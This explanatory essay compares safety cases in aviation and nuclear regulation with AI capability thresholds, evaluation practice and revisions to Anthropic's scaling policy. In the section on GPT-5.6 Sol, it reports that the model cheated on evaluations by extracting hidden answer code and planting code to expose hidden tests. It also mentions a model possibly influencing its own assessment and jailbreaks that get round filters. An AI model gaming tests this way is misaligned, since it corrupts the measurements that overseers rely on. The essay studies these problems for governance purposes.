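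He thought many military safety cases had the same faults. They were too long, outside contractors wrote them with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and the contractors set out to prove the system was safe. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for danger.

Cullen's method therefore depends on the reviewer. A company that writes a safety case wants it approved, so someone else needs the expertise to notice when 40% of the hazards are unresolved and the authority to send the document back.

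### The Boeing 787 battery

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write "special conditions" for a single aircraft design when its ordinary rules don't cover a new feature. Boeing wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787, but the FAA's battery rules dated from when aircraft used lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries. In 2007, the FAA issued special conditions for the new batteries. One required the design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. This condition was a general principle rather than a detailed rule, because it specified the result and left Boeing to decide how to achieve it and to supply most of the proof.

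Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would overheat and release hot gas and fluid less than once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, another overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours.

If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of such events in that time would have been:

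52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the estimate. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but they are enough to show the estimate was badly wrong.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the Boston fire in 2014. An internal short circuit had overheated one cell, and the heat had spread to the others. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread. The board blamed Boeing for not requiring a design that could cope with the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission during certification.

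The special condition had described almost exactly what went wrong in Boston. The weakness was in how Boeing showed compliance and how the FAA checked it. In 2008, a few months after the FAA issued the conditions, the standards body RTCA published more demanding tests for lithium batteries, but the FAA did not require Boeing to use them on the 787. Having to adopt each new test would have made planning difficult for Boeing, but the technology was new and had very little flight experience, and the first passenger flight was still three years away.

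The FAA grounded U.S. 787s in January 2013, and other countries grounded theirs. Boeing added insulation between the battery cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. The new design is still meant to prevent cell failures, but the aircraft's safety no longer depends on preventing every one. Flights resumed that April.

### Reactors whose developers propose the criteria

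The general design criteria of 1971 were for water-cooled reactors. A criterion about pumping emergency water into the core may be useless or even dangerous for a reactor full of sodium, so a company that wants to build a reactor cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt has to propose its own principal design criteria for the NRC to accept or reject. In 2018 the NRC published guidance that adapts the old criteria to other designs, but companies can depart from it if they justify it.

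To help with this, an industry project led by the utility Southern Company developed a method that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published in 2019 as NEI 18-04. The NRC endorsed it, with clarifications, the following year. A company using the method works through roughly these steps:

1. It lists the things that could go wrong and estimates how often each would happen.
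2. It estimates the radiation dose that someone at the site boundary would receive from each event, and compares the dose with a target that depends on the event's frequency.
3. It works out which equipment keeps the events within their targets, and holds that equipment to stricter requirements.
4. It adds up the risk from all the events and checks whether there are enough independent layers of protection.

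The target is 1 rem for an event expected once in 100 years, 25 rem for one expected once in 10,000 years, and 750 rem for one expected once in 2 million years. Straight lines join these points on logarithmic scales, so an event expected once in 1,000 years has a target of 5 rem. The overall risk to neighbours must stay within the 1986 safety goals.

The method is much more explicit about risk than the 1971 criteria, and it works for any kind of reactor. But the company has to estimate accident frequencies for a design that may never have run. Suppose an accident would actually happen 3 times in 10,000 years, but analysts estimate 3 times in 100,000 years. The target dose rises from about 12 rem to about 54, and the company may also hold the relevant equipment to weaker requirements. The 787 battery estimate was wrong by far more than a factor of ten. NEI 18-04 addresses the risk of such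 errors partly by requiring analysts to consider uncertainty and partly through the layers of protection, which should still help if an estimate is wrong.

#### Part 53 and the 2025 executive order

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write new regulations suitable for any reactor technology. The NRC proposed them in October 2024 as Part 53. The proposed rule did not include the 1986 goals, so applicants would suggest their own measures of a plant's overall risk and the levels it should meet. The NRC has since finalised Part 53. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, point out that Part 53 changes what the NRC reviews but not the review process, in which applicants submit documents and the staff reply with questions.

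Such reviews can be very expensive. Dave and colleagues report that NuScale, which designed a small water-cooled reactor, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work on its application for design approval. This was partly because NuScale kept changing the design during the review, including the valves of the emergency cooling system, and NRC staff had to examine the changes. NuScale and the NRC also lost time arguing about which events were "credible" enough to protect against, because nobody had defined the word. Kaplow expected standards to be expensive in this way, because people have to interpret them case by case.

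In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. Dave and colleagues use past reviews to reconstruct a typical one, which takes 42 months and costs $89 million. They have some reason to emphasise the delays because they are promoting software agents to speed up the exchange of documents, but a cut to 18 months would be large even if their baseline is somewhat too high. The order also requires the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and finish the new rules by November 2026. Late in 2026, applicants could therefore choose between Part 53 and the older licensing routes while the NRC was rewriting much of the rest of its rulebook.

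Broad criteria make short deadlines harder to meet. When a company proposes its own criteria, the NRC has to judge them as well as the design, which takes more expert time per application. Dave and colleagues note that the NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone in 2023. Deadlines do give applicants a reason to finish their designs before they apply, which would have helped NuScale. In December 2025, NRC staff completed a safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months. The application used NEI 18-04, but it was only for a construction permit, and the harder questions about the finished plant will be reviewed for the operating licence.

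### Beginning with principles for AI

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that AI regulation start with broad requirements and become more detailed over time. Lawmakers would first require developers of the most capable models to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, and would set detailed rules only where enough is known. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The EU has done something similar by pairing broad duties in its AI Act with a more specific Code of Practice.

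The proposal depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues state openly:

- People understand the risks of advanced AI poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
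- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. Most of the assumptions seem reasonable, but the fourth and fifth together create a problem. If developers' incentives are poor, someone has to watch them closely, and the regulator lacks enough expertise to do it. The plan therefore depends heavily on third parties early on, or on hiring very quickly. Fees could help. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, at about $318 per hour of staff time, so a developer with a complicated case pays for the extra work.

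Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about legitimacy also applies to general principles. A principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" leaves the hardest choice, how safe they should be, to whoever interprets it. That will usually be the developer until the regulator can interpret the principle properly.

Schuett and colleagues expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements. Kaplow's comparison suggests adding a rule once the same question has come up many times and the answer has stopped changing. Protection of model weights may reach that point before tests for dangerous capabilities do, because companies have decades of experience with computer security. Limits are often harder to tighten once businesses depend on a technology, so lawmakers might also set a date for deciding which principles to turn into rules.

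### What an AI safety case must contain

A safety case is a natural partner for broad principles, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer without telling it how to build the system. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, uses safety cases. Traditionally, Khlaaf and Myers West explain, a safety case covers a specific application in a defined environment, and its author also has to show that the safety targets are well founded. For Heron, that could mean:

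| Part of the case | What Heron's developer would supply |
|---|---|
| Scope | This version of Heron, offered online to vetted customers, with the weights kept private |
| Claim | Heron adds no more than one expected death a year from biological attacks |
| Basis for the limit | Who chose one death a year, and why |
| Hazards | A customer evades the filter, a thief copies the weights, a vetted customer turns out to be an attacker |
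| Argument | Why controlling these hazards would keep the added risk below the limit |
| Evidence | Results from filter tests, attempted break-ins and checks on customers |
| Possible defeaters | The best reasons to think the argument is wrong, with the developer's answers |

The last row matters because of what happened with the Nimrod. Khlaaf and Myers West note that safety engineers already use "defeaters" to counter the tendency to look only for supporting evidence. A developer should also say when the case expires. For example, most of this argument would no longer hold if the developer published Heron's weights.

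Engineers often grade a safeguard by how much it reduces risk. On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, level 1, the lowest grade, cuts risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 4 cuts it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. With ten attempted attacks a year, Heron needed safeguards that removed about 90% of the added risk, the bottom of level 1. With 100 attempts, it would need safeguards that removed about 99%, where level 2 begins.

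The evidence needed grows with the grade. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous requests, the developer could test it on 299 randomly chosen requests and see it block them all:

0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.05

Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a miss. Even that would not be conclusive, because attackers don't choose their requests at random and can keep reusing a wording that works.

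### Whether AI safety cases deserve the name

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" without the agreed risk limits that gave it meaning. In older industries, society first decides how much risk to accept, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. They criticise Google DeepMind's framework for reversing this order by using a safety case to help set the target for a safeguard. They also find unverifiable claims in the field, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". Officials who see the term may assume that a model has met the requirements used in older industries.

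They also object that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so an argument that it is safe "in general" has no clear meaning. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular design for particular conditions.

A structured argument can be useful before anyone has agreed on a limit. Heron's developer can argue for a narrower claim, such as that vetted customers cannot get more help with a known pathogen from Heron than from a textbook. Outsiders can test that claim without deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Writing the argument down also shows where a limit is needed, which is hard to see in a long report of test scores. If companies had to wait for an agreed limit, they would probably keep releasing models with less explanation.

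Khlaaf and Myers West leave some room for this by accepting that the same methods of argument can serve purposes other than safety, under the broader name "assurance case". Using that name for the narrower claims would remove the false reassurance with almost no drawback, but it would not give a regulator grounds to conclude that Heron is safe enough to release. To conclude that, the regulator needs a limit, such as the 1 in 1,000 a year that offshore operators have, and a reviewer willing to say that a developer has not met it.

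## How evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

People who evaluate AI models usually have only a sentence describing the threshold, whereas someone reviewing an offshore platform has a numerical limit to apply. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds described a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the capability, get the model to perform at its best, score its work, set a pass mark and judge what the results mean. They have discretion at every step, so they can reach a different verdict without any change to the threshold's wording.

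### From wording to verdict

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released that February, has examples of all five steps.

Anthropic could not ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so it used proxy tasks, such as virology questions, design problems on a computer, and trials in which scientists wrote laboratory protocols with the model's help. It was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. If hands-on skill is an attacker's main obstacle, written tests exaggerate the danger.

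The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model that refuses dangerous questions may fail a test it could otherwise pass, so Anthropic also tested versions without the training to refuse, along with several snapshots from the training process. On most dangerous-capability tests, it counted the highest score. The software around a model, known as a scaffold, can affect the result just as much. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 passed that mark with an experimental scaffold, reaching 427-fold, but with the standard scaffold it reached less than half that and fell short.

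Then someone has to score the work. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task each time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.83

That is a reasonable measure of the help available to an attacker who can recognise the good attempt, but it exaggerates the help to a novice who can't.

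Anthropic changed the warning threshold in a trial where experts with PhDs wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people face when they carry out a protocol in the laboratory. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but a later model whose users average three would no longer trigger the warning.

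Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's framework, make the final judgment. They receive a report from the teams that ran the tests and a critique from a separate internal team. They don't have to follow any single score, even on a rule-in test, which is a harder test meant to show that a model has a capability.

Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could influence its own assessment this way, though it found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such goals.

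### When a model passes every rule-out test

Anthropic had two biology thresholds at the time. The lower one covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and Anthropic already applied the safeguards it required. The higher one, called CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Opus 4.6 did very well on the automated tests for both.

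| Test | Threshold | Reference mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Lower | 22.1%, the average expert score | 48.3% |
| Two long virology tasks | Lower | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 79% and 90% |
| Creative biology questions | Higher | 14%, the score of biology PhDs on some of the questions | 60.3% |
| Six short computing tasks in biology | Higher | Lower marks set with outside partners | Passed all six |

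Anthropic concluded that its automated tests for the higher threshold were "largely saturated", meaning models now score so high that the tests no longer help rule out the capability.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models would pass a certain exam. If only 10% of harmless models pass it, a pass raises the chance of danger to about 71%. Once 90% of harmless models pass the same exam with the same pass mark, a pass raises the chance only to about 22%, so evaluators learn almost nothing from it.

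Anthropic argues that a model can pass every test a company set in advance without having crossed the threshold, because passing a rule-out test proves little. This is correct, but it means that a company needs harder tests ready before models pass all the easy ones. Otherwise it has to improvise the decisive evidence when a finished model is already awaiting release.

In one of Anthropic's trials with people, 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan new biological workflows, either with the model or with only the internet. Anthropic had registered two conditions for concern: a significant difference between the groups and at least some complete successes. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was likely to succeed. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed CBRN-4, but admitted that the verdict was less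 clear than it would like.

Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the third version of its framework that month. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer studies had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

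### The wet-lab trial

The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

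The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was completing three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that biologists use as a laboratory tool. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

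Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial was too small to reliably detect even a large effect. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from about 6.6% to 12%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. If they had tripled the odds, it would have found one 73% of the time.

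Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because the researchers had preregistered the study, they could not make any of these the main result.

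In an analysis they added later, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Because that range includes a doubling but not a tripling, the result offers some reassurance to a company that would act only on a tripling, but not to one that would act on a doubling.

The trial also did not cover a whole attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, especially for newer models. When they published it in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6.

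The trial provided good evidence that exam scores can overstate practical help. The models had scored high on written biology tests, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### A survey of sixteen people

Automated tests of research ability had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The company asked 16 technical employees whether the model was more likely than not to be able to do this within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already.

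Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The share who thought it did, or soon would, fell from 31% to zero without any new test of the model. Anthropic had a reason to ask, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. But it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, much as Heron's developer might look only for errors that had raised the score.

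In the same system card, Anthropic called assessments like this "difficult and subjective" and said its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the most reassuring answer available to employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. One of the five employees also never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic's statement that all 16 thought the model fell short was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully replacing anyone.

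METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's verdict was therefore probably right, but METR needed evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

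In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

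| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the standard rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6's time horizon is nearly seven working weeks.

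The rule for scoring cheating can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure (8 of 20), 57% if evaluators drop those attempts (8 of 14), and 70% if cheating counts as success (14 of 20). If the threshold is 50%, the model crosses it under every rule but the first, so a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards will prefer that rule, while a rival will prefer the third. Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before the run, when nobody knows how it will affect the result.

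The best way to score cheating depends on the threshold. For a threshold about automating research, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the research. But this rule can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had not found the shortcut. For a threshold about cyberattacks, breaking into the test environment may be better evidence of danger than producing the intended answer.

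METR had a standard rule before the run, but it still published all three results and considered none of them robust, because the answer depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. An evaluator could also decide in advance how much cheating makes a run invalid and what to do if that happens. Without a usable measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it to judge that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

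### Acting on doubt or waiting for proof

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has or wait for proof. Anthropic says it has taken the cautious course in such cases, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not clearly place the model below its lower biology threshold. OpenAI likewise announced that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical cyber threshold, and later concluded that it did.

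Which approach makes more sense depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose that releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards would do $1 billion of expected harm, and that safeguards costing $20 million would prevent all of it. They are worth adding if the chance that the model has crossed exceeds:

$20 million ÷ $1 billion = 2%

If a model that has crossed a threshold would cause $1 billion of harm without a $20 million filter, a developer that waited until it was 90% sure of the crossing could accept almost $900 million of expected harm to save $20 million. But if crossing the threshold means halting development, at a cost of $800 million, the expected harm exceeds the cost only when the chance of a crossing is above 80%. A developer can therefore reasonably add a filter even when the evidence is weak and require stronger evidence before halting, unless the potential harm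 is so great that even a small chance of it justifies a halt.

Another problem with waiting for proof is that it may come too late. The wet-lab trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended. Waiting also rewards a developer for not looking very hard for proof.

Acting on doubt has problems too. Once every new model passes the easy tests, a developer can't rule out the capability for any of them, so the threshold no longer separates one model from another. Doubt also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

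Developers can also apply the cautious standard selectively. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic prepared the misalignment risk report that its research threshold would have required, so that it did not have to rely on its subjective verdict about whether the model had crossed that threshold. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also reported substantial uncertainty about CBRN-4, but did not apply the next level of safeguards. The two thresholds require different measures, which may justify the difference. But a developer that wants others to rely on a "cannot rule out" standard should say beforehand how much doubt triggers it.

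### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's framework of July 2026 contains a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, two things must be true:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
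- AI's automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the increase.

Evaluators can judge a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged Claude Sonnet 5 to be below its research threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning holds only if the verdict on Mythos 5 was right.

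Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Anthropic described outside testing as consistent with both judgements.

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI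 accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez also reports METR's wider range for the speed-up itself, 1.3 to 3 times.

With an estimate this close to 2, small choices decide the verdict:

- **Which models count.** Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces the estimate from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's report. He attributes the last increase to the inclusion of unreleased models.
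- **The starting rate.** METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by 10% then, 1.9 times that rate is about 2.1 times the rate without AI.
- **AI's share.** If total progress must double, 1.9 is just short. If AI's contribution alone must double the pace, 80% of the extra 0.9 gives only about 1.7, and the total would have to reach 2.25.

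Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the investigation, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

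*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic then gave different answers on consecutive days about whether the threshold had been met. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. Including expectations lets the company prepare before the speed-up is complete, but it also makes the date when the threshold is crossed depend on the company's own forecast.

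Outsiders had much better access than in earlier assessments. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). When METR reviewed Opus 4.6, it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight.

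Readers of the November investigation still can't check its most important judgment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but Anthropic could show the evidence to a second independent evaluator, who could say whether 80% is a reasonable estimate.

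## How Anthropic has revised its thresholds

Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It was applying the fifth wording of that threshold since October 2024. The company has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since September 2023. The dates and changes below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

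| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sep 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | Oct 2024 | Less detailed rules for testing, and a first threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | Mar 2025 | Two levels for AI research, and a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | Feb 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | Apr 2026 | AI research threshold reworded |
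| 3.2 | Apr 2026 | An outside trust gains a say over external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | Jul 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again, and fewer staff see full risk reports |

### Looser testing rules in 2024

Version 1.0 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models Anthropic had at the time, and the stricter ASL-3 would apply to more dangerous ones. Anthropic defined both in detail and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

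The first version also required a sixfold buffer in testing, so that a test would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous capability. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the test gives a warning at 100. A developer that tests at 99 units, and again after a fourfold increase, would get no warning from the first test but would get one from the second, at 396 units, before the model reaches 600.

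After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and published four shortfalls.

| Shortfall | What changed in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| The latest tests finished three days after the three-month deadline | The interval became six months |
| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy | The policy no longer specified tests in advance |
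| Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step | Anthropic began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Informal estimates replaced the buffer |

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and a three-day delay is trivial. It also deserves credit for publishing the list. But in three of the four cases, the new policy gave the company more freedom. For example, it could have dealt with the late tests by allowing a week's grace, but it doubled the interval between tests instead.

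Anthropic said it changed its three-month testing deadline because the deadline made teams test often when they should have been improving the tests. That is plausible, since tests that fail to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic also said its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Version 2.0 of its policy replaced set tests with a requirement that the company argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, but it also let the company choose the evidence after seeing the model.

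### Two promises narrowed in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the safeguards of the level below. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. The changelog recorded the dropped promise, but the summary on the company's website mentioned only the new one.

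Anthropic had not published the ASL-4 tests it promised in 2023, but few people seem to have noticed until 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the omission. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was correct, but the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4.

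Anthropic changed the security standard even closer to the launch. On 14 May, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the list of people from whom the standard had to protect its model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. This was a material change in Zhu's sense because it altered the scope of the commitment, though Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote.

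Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the filters for almost any request, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable about likelihood, but a thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model permanently, while a company can patch its filters after a jailbreak. In the changelog, Anthropic explains why it wanted a narrower standard but doesn't say whether its defences would have met the older one.

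### Five wordings for one threshold

Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research. The closest was one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability did not by itself require ASL-3, so it made replication a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research.

| Date | What counts as a crossing | What it would catch |
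|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically speeding up "effective scaling" | A model that replaces a junior researcher, even if progress does not speed up |
| Mar 2025 | The same two abilities as separate levels, called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | The same models, with stricter duties for the dramatic speed-up |
| Feb 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | A dramatic speed-up, and perhaps a doubling of researchers' productivity |
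| Apr 2026 | A doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | A dramatic speed-up only |
| Jul 2026 | A doubling compared with both the expected rate without AI and the fastest sustained rate before AI, or models that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost | A speed-up likely to lead to an even greater one, or full replacement |

Under the first two wordings, a model crossed a threshold if it could do a junior researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do this, although it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which no longer had that threshold.

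As part of the old duty, a company whose model crossed AI R&D-4 had to explain the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals and how the company had reduced that risk. Version 3.0 moved this subject to regular reports and to a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage. But Anthropic no longer had an early warning level for research ability. The July text says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards.

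#### Productivity and progress

The February wording was ambiguous, because compressing two years of progress into one could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training each grow threefold in a year:

3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in one year

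9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in two years

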